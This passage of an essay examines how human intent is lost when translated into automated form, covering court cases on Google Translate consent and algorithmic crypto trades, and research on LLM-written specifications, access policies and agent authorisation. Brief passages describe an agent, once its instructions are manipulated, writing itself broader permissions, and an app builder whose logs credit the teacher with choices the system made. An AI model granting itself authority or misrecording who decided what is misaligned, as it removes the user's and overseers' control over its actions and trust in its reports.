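Oracle supplied Flexcube, but the program originated at Citi. Banking Dive traces it to a software business that the bank spun off, and Oracle bought the bank's 41% stake in that business in 2005. In its annual filing, Citi blamed human error at the bank and at an outside vendor, together with limitations in its loan systems, according to Zacks' *Citi (C) Revises Q4 Earnings Downward Due to Revlon Case Impact*. Citibank does not appear to have made a public claim against Oracle or Wipro over the payment, though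 a private settlement is possible. Customers do sometimes sue over Flexcube. Finextra's *AIB claims EUR84m over bungled Flexcube deployment* reports that Allied Irish Bank sought nearly €84 million from Oracle's subsidiary over a failed installation. A claim over the Revlon payment would have been harder to make. Citibank could have complained of an unsafe default and a warning that did not state the amount, but Oracle could have answered that the bank's own manual explained how to use all three fields.

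## Two court rulings: consent through Google Translate and trades made by a program

Citibank's reviewers could have looked up what their three fields did. In two other disputes, both from 2017, nobody was in a position to check the formal version before it took effect. The first began on a Kansas highway, where an officer used a translation program to question a driver. The driver said yes to a question in faulty Spanish that the officer could not read, and a court had to decide whether he had consented to a search. The second involved a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, where two programs traded at about 250 times the market rate in the middle of the night, with no person watching. The court in that case had to decide whether the trades stood.

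### "¿Puedo buscar el auto?"

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting of the Kansas Highway Patrol stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish and answered. The US District Court for the District of Kansas describes what followed in its ruling, *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018). Wolting issued a warning, said "Adios", and then asked if he could ask more questions. Cruz-Zamora eventually mentioned that he had $7,700 cash in the car. By his own account, Wolting then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his eyes and then at the car. He testified that Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal his money.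 Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

Google Translate translated "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The verb *buscar* means to look for something, whereas a Spanish speaker who wanted to search a car would normally use *registrar*. The same tool translated the Spanish sentence back into English as "Can I find the car". Wolting's English was clear enough, so the fault was in the translation, which used the wrong sense of "search".

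Neither man could tell that the translation differed from what Wolting meant, because Wolting could not read the Spanish and Cruz-Zamora, who could, did not know what Wolting meant. Wolting could have caught this error in a few seconds by translating the Spanish back into English with the same tool. This check is not reliable in general, because a tool can make the same mistake in both directions and return the original sentence.

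*"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, separates two questions in the case: whether the consent was valid and, if not, whether the officer could rely on the tool in good faith.

On the first, the prosecution had to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". Judge Carlos Murguia found that it had not. The patrol car's camera recorded what Cruz-Zamora said, but there was no record of what Wolting typed or what the screen showed, so the court had his yes without the question he was answering. Immediately before saying yes, Cruz-Zamora had said that he did not understand. He had also said something about going to look for a thing in front of the car, which may be how he understood *buscar*. Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter who reviewed the recording, counted nine times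 during the stop when he said he did not understand. He answered what was probably a question about his driving licence with "Do you have a driver for the license?", as if reading it back.

Even an ordinary approval log would normally have recorded the question. The prosecution had the burden of proof, so the missing record counted against the side that had used the tool.

However, if Cruz-Zamora did tell Wolting not to steal his money, he probably understood that Wolting was about to go into the car. Murguia recounts the testimony about this remark but does not weigh it in his analysis. It would not have settled the matter, since a person can understand that a search is coming without knowing that he may refuse it, and Cruz-Zamora testified that he did not know he had a choice.

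### Relying on a tool one cannot check

The prosecution's second argument was that Wolting had acted in good faith. American courts exclude evidence from unlawful searches to deter police misconduct, so they sometimes admit it when an officer reasonably relied on somebody else's mistake. The prosecution said the mistake was Google's. It added that an officer who speaks no Spanish could not check a human interpreter's work either.

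Murguia rejected this. He accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal, especially when better options exist. Gardner and a second interpreter, Johana Garcia, had testified that the tool was suitable only for literal translation. An officer who cannot check either a human interpreter's translation or the program's has more reason to choose the more reliable of the two. A human interpreter can also notice confusion, rephrase the question, and testify later about what she asked.

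It is less clear how much of the blame is Wolting's. The court recorded in its order that he did not know a live translator was available, but later counted against him his acknowledgment that he had other options. The Highway Patrol had no policy against using Google Translate, and apparently nobody had told him about the alternative. The Patrol could also have had a person translate the question once and printed it on a card, since it is much the same at every stop. In *Hernandez*, a Kansas case from 1995, the driver had read a search request written in Spanish and agreed to it, and the court upheld his consent. Suppressing the drugs made the state bear the consequences of the mistranslation, but it did not divide the fault between the trooper and his employer, and Google was not a party to the case.

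A federal court in Texas had reached the opposite result a year earlier. In *Salas Antuna*, which Murguia discusses, an officer looked up a phrase in Google Translate and asked "Puedo buscar?" while pointing to his eyes and the vehicle. The court conceded that the phrase was imprecise but held that the officer had reasonably relied on it. The verb was the same as in the Kansas case, but the Texas officer had first asked in English and the driver had responded by opening the trunk, so the court had evidence of understanding that did not depend on the translation.

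In 2021, a court in Pennsylvania took the same approach as the Kansas court. According to *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*, a case note on a Fourth Amendment website, the court in *Ramirez-Mendoza* found some of the translations nonsensical and held that the prosecution had not proved consent. The court still allowed the evidence under the "automobile exception", which lets police search a car without a warrant or consent if they have good enough grounds to suspect it holds evidence of a crime.

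None of these rulings binds other courts, and the technical part of Murguia's reasoning is out of date. The interpreters told him that Google Translate could not use context. Translation tools built on language models can use the whole conversation, and would be much more likely to translate "search the car" correctly. A court might now find it reasonable to rely on such a tool, but it would still want to know what the screen had shown.

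### A fallback price of ten bitcoin

The second ruling, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), concerns an exchange run by Quoine, where people traded one cryptocurrency for another. B2C2, a trading firm, traded there through a program that did not interpret language. One of the firm's directors, Maxime Boonen, had written the program almost alone.

Boonen's program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped if there were too few usable orders, so he gave it a fallback price, which he called a "deep price". For sales of ether, the fallback was 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. He had first tried a much higher figure, then 50, before settling on 10.

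On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program, which placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied. The program could no longer fetch outside prices and stopped placing new ether orders. Quoine got no warning because somebody had switched off the notification. The existing orders ran out over six days.

Two customers, Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April the exchange's software took the nearly empty order book as a sign that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The best available price was by then B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades the two customers bought about 309 ether:

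309.25 ether × 10 bitcoin = about 3,092 bitcoin

309.25 ether × 0.04 bitcoin = about 12 bitcoin at the market rate

The software did not check whether they could pay. Pulsar owned about 13.5 bitcoin, and the exchange sold some 3,000 on its behalf.

Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's user agreement that made filled orders irreversible.

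B2C2's program did what Boonen had written it to do. The intent gap was in the other side's order, which was to buy "at the best available price". That phrase is a good substitute for "at about the market price" when the market is busy, but when the market is empty it allows any price, which neither Pulsar nor Quoine wanted. Quoine had designed the order, and it was unsound in the same way as the rule for the contractor's folder.

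### The programmer's state of mind

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knows about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on a person's knowledge, but no person knew about these contracts when they were formed.

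Four of the five judges rejected the argument for two reasons. The first was that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but had made no mistake about the price as a term of the contract. At common law, a mistaken assumption about the circumstances does not undo a contract.

The majority's other reason has wider consequences. Boonen's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. The majority held that for contracts made by such programs, a court must look to the programmer's state of mind. It should ask whether he knew, or ought to have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract forms, so a programmer who learns of a fault in the meantime and leaves the program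 running to exploit it cannot rely on his earlier ignorance of it.

Boonen easily met the test. The trial judge had accepted that he set the fallback mainly to keep the program running and protect the firm, and that he thought trades at that price unlikely. To fail it, he would have had to foresee what the majority called "a perfect storm". His email did not matter, because he sent it after the trades.

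Jonathan Mance, formerly a senior English judge, dissented, objecting that the majority's test is almost impossible to meet. A programmer cannot foresee a particular breakdown, so the mistaken party has to show that the programmer thought every trade at that price would be a mistake. Any rational purpose for the price, however remote, defeats the claim. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He found the answer in Boonen's email, and considered it unconscionable to keep a windfall that one immediately recognises as the result of a major error.

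The majority thought such a test artificial. The parties had chosen to let programs make their contracts, and imagining them meeting on a trading floor just before the deal would give them a right of review they had not bargained for. This objection has force, because an exchange is less useful if a losing party can reopen trades afterwards. But Mance limited his rule to glaring errors, and he would have used a flexible remedy that a court could refuse if the bitcoin had already passed to an innocent buyer. He also thought that Quoine's carelessness should not decide the matter, since the same question would have arisen if a mouse had chewed through the cable and nobody had been at fault.

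The result looks harsher than the one in Citibank's case, where the lenders lost partly because they should have noticed the mistake. B2C2 noticed the mistake within hours, and its claim still succeeded. The main legal difference is that Revlon's lenders were not yet entitled to repayment, whereas B2C2's contracts entitled it to the bitcoin immediately. Once the majority had found those contracts valid, unjust enrichment was not a ground for undoing them.

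### Tools whose makers cannot predict them

The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". That leaves open whose mental state matters when such a system makes the contract and no person is involved at the time, which *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers.

Suppose B2C2 had used a language model to set its prices, and the model had offered ether at 10 bitcoin. The majority first asked why the programmer made the program produce its output. Here that question would have no answer, because nobody wrote the price or a rule leading to it. The model's maker would probably be another company, whose engineers had never heard of the exchange. If a court considered only what those engineers knew, it would find no knowledge of any mistake, and B2C2 could keep whatever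 its model gained. The commentators Low and Mik, whom the majority quotes, had a similar worry about automated trading in general. They feared that a party unaware it is making a contract might become immune to the doctrine of mistake, because it cannot know that the other side is mistaken.

Determinism is the wrong place to draw the line. The majority treated a program that repeats itself as one that does only what its programmer told it to do. Both descriptions fit Boonen's code, but a program can meet the first without meeting the second. A language model with its random choices switched off can give the same answer to the same prompt every time, even though its maker could not have predicted that answer. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had chosen the number 10 and could explain why.

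For less predictable tools, a court could look instead at what the person running the tool knew. The majority's wording allows this, since it refers to "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer. The trial judge had contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender, where the relevant knowledge is that of whoever puts in the ingredients. A tool that acts on a typed instruction is more like the blender in this respect. A trader who tells a model to look for sellers who have mispriced their goods knows the kind of mistake he hopes to exploit, even if he cannot foresee the trade. Singapore law also treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, so a trader who suspects that his model exploits such mistakes would gain little by avoiding finding out.

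That approach still doesn't cover a deployer who honestly expected nothing unusual. Mance's test does, because it depends only on how the result would look to an informed trader, without requiring anyone to have predicted it. This makes it better suited to unpredictable tools than the rule that prevailed.

### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can enact. It adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. The Model Law applies to both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators.

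Article 7 attributes an automated act to a person in two steps. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies between them, and the rules of a trading platform can supply one. Otherwise, the act is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

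The guide describes attribution as finding the person "behind" the output, so that nobody can treat the system itself as the actor. Other law determines who is liable, and the Model Law does not affect any claim a user may have against the company that supplied the system.

The drafters considered a rule, much like the one in *Quoine*, for determining a person's state of mind from the design of the system and the circumstances in which it went into operation. They dropped it because legal systems and situations vary too much, and left the question to judges.

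Article 8, which is optional, comes closer to Mance's view. One party may not rely on the other's automated act if the other could not reasonably have expected the act, and if the first party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other did not expect it. For the Singapore trades, the first condition is arguable, because Pulsar could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, but Quoine might have expected an order with no price limit to go wrong in an empty market. The second condition depends on when B2C2's knowledge is assessed, which the article does not specify. The condition fails if the relevant time is the moment of the trade, but Boonen's email satisfies it if the relevant time is when B2C2 tried to enforce the trades.

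So far, mostly more model texts have followed. In 2025 the Commonwealth produced a Model Law on Digital Trade that covers automated contracting, as CILJ reports. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes it as a way to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer laws. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts the same year. For contracts between businesses, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the Institute had not approved as of May. UNCITRAL (2026) publishes a table of countries that have enacted its model laws, but the latest law in the September edition is from 2022, so the table doesn't show whether any country has enacted the 2024 text.

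### Who had accepted the tool

The court did not hold Cruz-Zamora to his spoken yes, but Pulsar's trades were treated as valid even though nobody at Pulsar had approved them. This is partly because the two areas of law protect different things. A person who consents to a search gives up a constitutional protection against the state, so the state must show that he understood. A trader's private understanding matters much less, because the other side needs to be able to rely on the deal.

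The two cases also differ in what the parties had accepted beforehand. B2C2 and Pulsar had both joined an exchange on which programs made the contracts, whereas Cruz-Zamora had not agreed that Google Translate's output would count as anyone's words. Wolting chose to use Google Translate, and the state lost its evidence when the translation failed. Quoine was likewise responsible for the consequences of its own software, since it was liable to B2C2 for cancelling the trades.

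The outcome is hardest on Pulsar, which had accepted the exchange's rules but had no part in the password change and got no notice before the software traded on its account. The majority compared Pulsar to a buyer who overpays because a third party has told him something false. The sale stands if the seller didn't know about the falsehood, and the buyer's complaint is against the person who misled him. By that reasoning, Pulsar would naturally direct any claim at Quoine, but Quoine's user agreement disclaimed responsibility for losses from using the exchange.

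## Software specifications and access rules written from plain language

The order that Quoine's software placed for Pulsar had no maximum price, and nobody noticed the omission until the market was empty. Programmers can guard against such omissions with a specification, a formal statement of what a program must do, which a computer can use to check the program. Most programs have no specification, because writing one takes time and skill. Language models can now draft specifications and an organisation's access rules from ordinary sentences, but someone still has to decide whether the draft matches what the person wanted.

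### Two readings of "remove duplicates"

*Intent Formalization* uses the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" as an example. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one person might want [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another might want [1,3,4], which leaves out every number that appears more than once. A language model typically writes a program for the first reading. The program runs and looks right, so nothing warns a user who wanted the second.

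A specification can separate the two readings. For the second one, the article gives a postcondition, which is a condition that the program's output must satisfy. It has two parts:

1. Every number in the output appears exactly once in the input.
2. Every number that appears exactly once in the input is in the output.

The output [1,2,3,4] fails the first part because 2 appears twice in the input. The output [1,3,4] passes both parts. A computer can run this check on any list, so the user no longer has to read the program.

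The postcondition resolves only the ambiguity its author had in mind, so it still allows some odd results. [4,3,1] passes because neither part specifies an order. [1,1,3,4] also passes because nothing limits how often a number may appear in the output, though hardly anyone who asks a program to remove duplicates would accept a list with a new duplicate.

Even imperfect specifications are useful. *Intent Formalization* reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects.

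### Sound and complete specifications

Like the rule for the contractor's folder, this postcondition is complete but unsound, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* defines those terms. *Intent Formalization* reverses the terms, calling a specification sound if it does not reject correct programs and complete if it rejects incorrect ones.

| What the specification does | *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* | *Intent Formalization* |
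|---|---|---|
| Admits everything the user intended | Complete | Sound |
| Admits nothing the user did not intend | Sound | Complete |

A tool maker that advertises "sound" translations could therefore be promising that an access rule will allow no unwanted access, or only that it will block no wanted access. Below, the words keep the meanings they had in the folder example.

Reviewers can easily miss that a specification allows wrong outputs. *Intent Formalization* describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every item in the output to be in both lists, and it forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty output always satisfies it, because an empty list contains no item that could break either requirement. The specification also needed to require that every item the lists share appear in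 the output, which meant changing a one-way arrow (⇒) in the formal text to a two-way arrow (⇔).

An automated test exposed the mistake. The test starts from a correct example, such as the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] with the output [2,3]. It then replaces the output with a wrong one and checks whether the specification accepts it. The same method found three specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. But the correct examples have to come from someone who knows what the program is for.

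### What a proof leaves open

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, which testing cannot do. It shows that the program never does anything the specification rules out. If the specification rules out too little, the program can still be wrong even though the proof is valid.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* describes a test in which a language model formalised the same task 30 times. The task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Only five of the results were correct, and eight were the same wrong specification, which always allows −1 as an answer. A faulty program that never compares the first two numbers returns −1 for [6,0,1,2,3], although the list drops from 6 to 0 at the start, and the wrong specification accepts this answer. It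 would also accept a program that returned −1 for every list, and a computer could prove that this program met the specification.

A vote among the 30 attempts would have picked the wrong specification. The researchers instead had the model specify each task in two formal languages with different structures, and accepted a result only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. On one set of programming problems, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best alternative they tried; on another, it was 42.9% higher.

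Agreement between the two versions is good evidence that the model wrote them without mistakes. It is weaker evidence that they match what the user wanted, because a model that consistently interprets "remove duplicates" in one way may express that interpretation correctly in both languages. The researchers found that disagreement between the versions can reveal an ambiguity in the request.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the same limit for access rules. Ideally, a natural-language policy and its formal version would agree on every access decision, but nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous. According to the paper, existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result.

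Only the user can say whether a specification is right, but they may not have an answer ready. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems and distinguishes three reasons why a request may lack a detail. The user may not care how the detail is settled, or may have a definite answer but not have stated it. The user may also be undecided, but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them.

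Someone who asks a tool to remove duplicates from a list of numbers may never have thought about the order of the remaining numbers. If the tool shows them a specification that fixes the order, they have no earlier intention to compare it with, so they must decide then what order they want. It would be unfair to accuse the tool maker of mistranslating an intention the user did not yet have, but fair to object if the tool chose the order without asking.

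### One access rule from sentence to enforcement

Errors in access rules are especially hard for automated tools to find. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program tends to crash when it mishandles memory, so tools can detect the fault without knowing what anyone intended. But letting one user read another's record is a fault only if the policy forbids it, and the code does not state the policy.

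A wrong rule can also look natural. *RAISE* (2026) gives an example in Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. A requirement about payments contains an exception for the corporate network. Writing the exception as a separate rule produces valid Cedar but lets managers on that network issue payments outside business hours, which the requirement forbids.

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, try to reduce such errors by giving the language model as little to do as possible. Their system would process the manager's sentence, "contractors can read the project folder until Friday", roughly as follows:

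1. Template: the language model fills in a form. The rule is a permission, the subject is contractors, the action is read, the resource is the project folder, and the condition is that Friday has not passed. The software prevents the model from writing anything that does not fit the form.
2. Compiler: a program with fixed rules, and no language model, turns the form into a graph. It links contractors to the folder, labels the link "read" and attaches the condition. The same form always produces the same graph, and each link records which sentence it came from.
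3. Back-translation: a fixed template turns the rule into an English sentence. A separate call to a language model then judges whether the manager's original sentence states that rule. A person reviews any rule that fails.
4. Export: the system writes the policy to a file for the Policy Machine, the enforcement software of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The researchers tested the system on 714 sentences from public requirements documents for health records, course registration and a conference system. They judged 95.7% of the translations faithful to their sentences and found 31 errors. This standard is fairly generous because it allows minor problems, such as a name that is too general. Only 77.0% of the translations had no problem. In an access rule, a name that is too general can give access to more records than the sentence allows, which may matter to the people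 whose records they are. The researchers marked the translations themselves, with help from a language model, but without knowing which system had produced each one.

The checks sent 75 sentences to a person for review, and these contained 26 of the 31 errors. Back-translation accounts for only some of these detections. In 18 of the errors, the model had recorded a permission or duty merely as one thing belonging to another, so there was no rule to translate back. The system found 17 of these, mainly with simple checks for words such as "may" and "is shown". It found nine of the other 13 errors.

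Of the four errors that remained, one named the wrong object and three had lost a condition. Only four of the 31 errors were lost conditions, so the checks missed three of those four. The folder rule also lost a condition. "Contractors may read the project folder" is so close to the manager's own words that a judge checking whether her sentence states that rule can easily say yes.

The researchers also planted 650 errors in existing rules, and back-translation found 94.6% of them. The errors included wrong names, wrong actions and swapped permissions, but no missing conditions, so the result is weak evidence of how well back-translation finds omissions.

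Even a perfect translation could go wrong when it is exported, because the Policy Machine cannot check conditions. The ordinary export keeps "until Friday" only as a comment, so the contractors would have access forever. This happened to 98 of the 715 permissions in the test (13.7%). The back-translation would not reveal the problem, because the system produces the English sentence from the form and the graph, which still contain the condition. The manager could therefore read that access ends on Friday when the exported rule never expires, even though the language model made no mistake.

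To avoid this problem, Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves out every conditional permission and lists it for another program to handle. Conditional bans have the opposite problem because the Policy Machine applies them even when their conditions aren't met. For example, the rule "students cannot register after registration closes" would stop students from registering at all.

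In a further test, the Policy Machine gave the expected answer to all 390 access requests. Like a proof about a program, this shows that the machine follows the rules it receives, but not that those rules match what somebody meant.

### Who approves the translated rule

The person who requests a change to access rules is not always the right person to approve it. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* gives the example of a member of one laboratory who asks to use another laboratory's robot arm. A language model translates the request, and the policy owners of both laboratories must then authorise the change. The robotics laboratory knows best who should use its equipment. The design also limits the damage from a bad translation, since one request can change the rules of at most two groups.

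An owner can judge whether to grant the access shown on the screen, but not whether the requester asked for it. If someone requests access to a laboratory's robot arm and the tool confuses it with a camera in the same laboratory, the owner might still approve access to the camera. Her approval guards against access she does not want to give, but it is poor evidence that the tool interpreted the request correctly.

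How often requests are mistranslated depends heavily on the model. In NLAC's tests on a small network, GPT-4.1 translated 96.9% of requests correctly, and it did almost as well on requests that only implied what the user needed, such as "gitlab is not working". A much smaller model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, translated 72.7% of fully explicit requests correctly but only 9.3% of the implied ones. The deployer usually chooses the model, and the requester and the owner may not know about the choice.

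*AutoCedar* divides the approval into small parts. Its reviewer sees each condition in plain English beside the sentence it came from, and also approves the vocabulary the tool will use to write the rules. In one example, a musician lets "band members" download her new album. The tool can limit access to her own band by linking each album to a band and each band to its members. If it instead gives each user a role called "band member", members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the error because every later check uses the same vocabulary. The tool also asks the reviewer whether a list of permitted cases is complete when the text does not specify this.

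In 178 of 200 test cases, *AutoCedar* produced a policy equivalent to the reference policy, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote the policy directly. Its reviewer can be a person or another language model. If a model approves every part, the log will show approvals even though no person has confirmed the intention.

A more serious problem arises with AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending email. An agent needs permissions for each task, and its language model can write them from the user's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this circular, because "the model being authorized also produces the policy governing it". Someone who manipulates the model's instructions could get it to grant itself more authority.

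Three possible remedies have been proposed for systems that turn plain-language requests into permissions, but none yet comes with a guarantee. The system can show the user a readable list of permissions to approve, narrow or reject, which demands the user's attention. It can choose from templates that someone has approved in advance, which makes it less flexible. Or researchers can develop a formal theory of what plain-language requests mean, which does not yet exist. *ActGov* (2026) uses a different method for rules that an organisation sets in advance. The model only proposes rules, a solver searches them for gaps and conflicts, and administrators confirm the final set before the agent starts work.

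*Sapien* (2026) argues the opposite, that current models can write detailed policies that protect users well "without humans writing or auditing policies". The case for this is good, because a general-purpose agent needs different permissions for every request, and a person who had to review them all would soon stop reading them. *Sapien* also writes its policies from the user's own prompt, which the system trusts, so a malicious web page that the agent reads later does not influence them. Its security test is also demanding, because it checks whether a policy would permit any attack by an agent that an attacker fully controls.

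This addresses manipulation much better than misreading. A policy can block every attack and still permit something the user did not want, because the model misunderstood an honest request. At least nobody could then blame the user for a careless approval. The tool maker and the deployer would be responsible for the decision to rely on the model without review.

### Formal text, paraphrase or examples

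When a person reviews the translation, the tool can show it in at least three ways, and the folder rule illustrates how they differ.

The formal text shows the whole rule, but a missing end date is easy to overlook. Experts missed a similar gap in the "common elements" specification, and experiments on how well people read formal logic are also reason for caution. Even writing valid rules is hard. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 228 public software projects that used one of three policy languages. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' own policies, depending on the language, failed the official validation tool.

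A paraphrase is easier to read, so it is the obvious choice for most users, including someone about to sign a purchase mandate for a shopping agent. Its weakness is that readers can easily miss what it leaves out. "Contractors can read the project folder" looks like a harmless short version of what the manager typed. "Contractors can read the project folder, with no end date" would alert her, but only if the tool maker had designed the paraphrase to mention missing limits.

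The third way is to ask about a concrete case, such as "A contractor opens the folder next Tuesday. Should this work?" The manager can answer at once, without having to notice that anything is missing. It is hard to choose the right case from the huge number of possible ones.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, have a method for choosing. Their system, TiCoder, has a language model write several candidate programs for one request, together with a set of tests. It runs every test on every program and looks for tests on which the programs disagree. If a test splits the programs into a group that passes and a group that fails, its score is:

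size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

With ten programs, a test that splits them five and five scores 1, and one that splits them nine and one scores about 0.11. The system asks about the highest-scoring test first because either answer eliminates many programs.

One request in the paper was for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". A user who has only two sequences in mind answers no, and TiCoder discards every program that accepts that string. The approved tests remain as a record of what the user decided, which is more informative than a log entry of "approved".

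According to *Intent Formalization*, fifteen programmers in a controlled study judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they reported less mental effort with it. In a larger test with four language models, asking up to five questions raised the share of correct programs by about 46 percentage points. However, that test used a correct program in place of the user, so every answer was right, whereas a real user, such as a tired administrator, would make mistakes. The human study was early and small and used short benchmark problems, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary work. Some improvement is still plausible, because judging one case is much easier than judging a whole program.

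The method also cannot detect a misreading that all the candidate programs share, because no test about that point separates them and every such test scores 0. If every program kept one copy of each number, a user who wanted [1,3,4] might never see the question.

Access rules suit this approach better than programs do. Vatsa and colleagues describe a solver for Cedar that can compare two policies over all possible requests and, if one allows a request that the other does not, produce an example. If the manager's sentence were translated twice, once with an end date and once without, such a solver could find a visit after Friday that only one of them allows, and the tool could ask her about it.

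*Reparo* also checks access rules against concrete requests, but the expected answers come from a second language model that has read the application's code and documentation. Manual review confirmed between 91.5% and 96.9% of the sampled answers. Mostofa and colleagues warn that the rules and the answers come from the same evidence and may contain the same mistakes. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) studies a related use of examples, in which a language model writes tests from the requirements early in development and the tests are later used to check the formal specification. In both cases, a person who reviewed the examples would add knowledge of what the user wants, which the models lack.

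Concrete cases could improve approval requests from AI agents too. Surapani and colleagues argue that "allow this action?" hides the authority the user is delegating. They propose showing the exact operation and its destination, the data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of what the user delegated. They also propose reserving these requests for consequential actions, so that people do not start approving them mechanically.

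### Accountable translation in a teachers' app builder

Most of these systems translate a sentence or two. The classroom software that Kadir and colleagues studied had a longer chain, in which a teacher's description passed through a compiler, a plan, a generated app and several checks. From six attempts by three account holders at a workshop, they developed a standard that they call accountable translation. It applies to any important change between what the teacher wrote and what the system built:

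- The change is attributable if someone can find out which model, template, rule or reviewer made it.
- It is inspectable if the teacher can compare the versions before and after.
- Its validation is properly scoped if each check states what it covered, so that a pass on one point does not look like a pass on everything.
- It is contestable if the teacher can accept, edit or reject the change in the language of teaching, without learning the system's internal terms.

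One attempt fell short on most of these points. The teacher had asked for an app to help students think critically about originality and the use of AI in their work, with fair judgement and individual dialogue. The system classified the request as "retrieval practice" and produced a flashcard exercise with a title that still suited the original idea. An automated check gave the app 95 against a pass mark of 60, but it covered the software's structure and security, not whether the app did what the teacher had asked. Another stage had added a request for manual review. An approver who saw only the title and the score would have had little reason to object.

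The stored records were misleading in another way. The system itself produced the clarifying answers, almost immediately after the teacher submitted the description, but the records labelled these events "clarification answered", which suggests that the teacher had resolved an ambiguity. Anyone who used these records to decide who was responsible for the flashcards could easily blame the teacher for a choice the software had made.

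Another account holder made four attempts and got no usable app. The stored error messages contained terms such as "reflection journal" but no guidance on what to change in the description. This person submitted the same revised description twice, two minutes apart, and the system extracted a different list of required features each time.

The teachers' own words made up between 2.0% and 7.5% of the expanded instructions. Some of the added text was useful because it covered matters the teachers had left out, such as accessibility and a review before anyone else could use the app. Following their short descriptions literally would have produced worse software. The problem is changes to what the teacher intended that the teacher cannot see or reverse.

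The study is too small to show how common these failures are. Some of the researchers had helped develop the system or run the workshop, and they neither ran the apps nor interviewed the teachers. But the lack of records about who decided what seems to be widespread. In the 198 systems they studied, Ram and colleagues found that designers rarely let users inspect the system's version of their intent, and rarely track which parts came from the user and which from the system.

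Kadir and colleagues propose a "semantic diff", a display that marks each of the teacher's requirements as preserved, changed, missing or unresolved, and flags anything the system added. For the flashcard app, it would have shown the request for dialogue about originality next to a recall exercise. Nobody has yet tested whether teachers would read it.

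## Signed mandates for shopping agents

A shopping agent is a program that uses a language model to find goods and pay for them on a person's behalf. The user may be asleep when it buys something, so the seller and the bank cannot rely on a click as evidence that she authorised the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides evidence through signed mandates, which are digital records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes Verifiable Intent as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised.

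Both companies have since contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how the parties to a purchase create and share the user's authorisation, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the work in April and treats both designs as a starting point for its own standard. Because of this, and because Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is still a draft, the rules may change considerably.

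### Two concert tickets for $1,000

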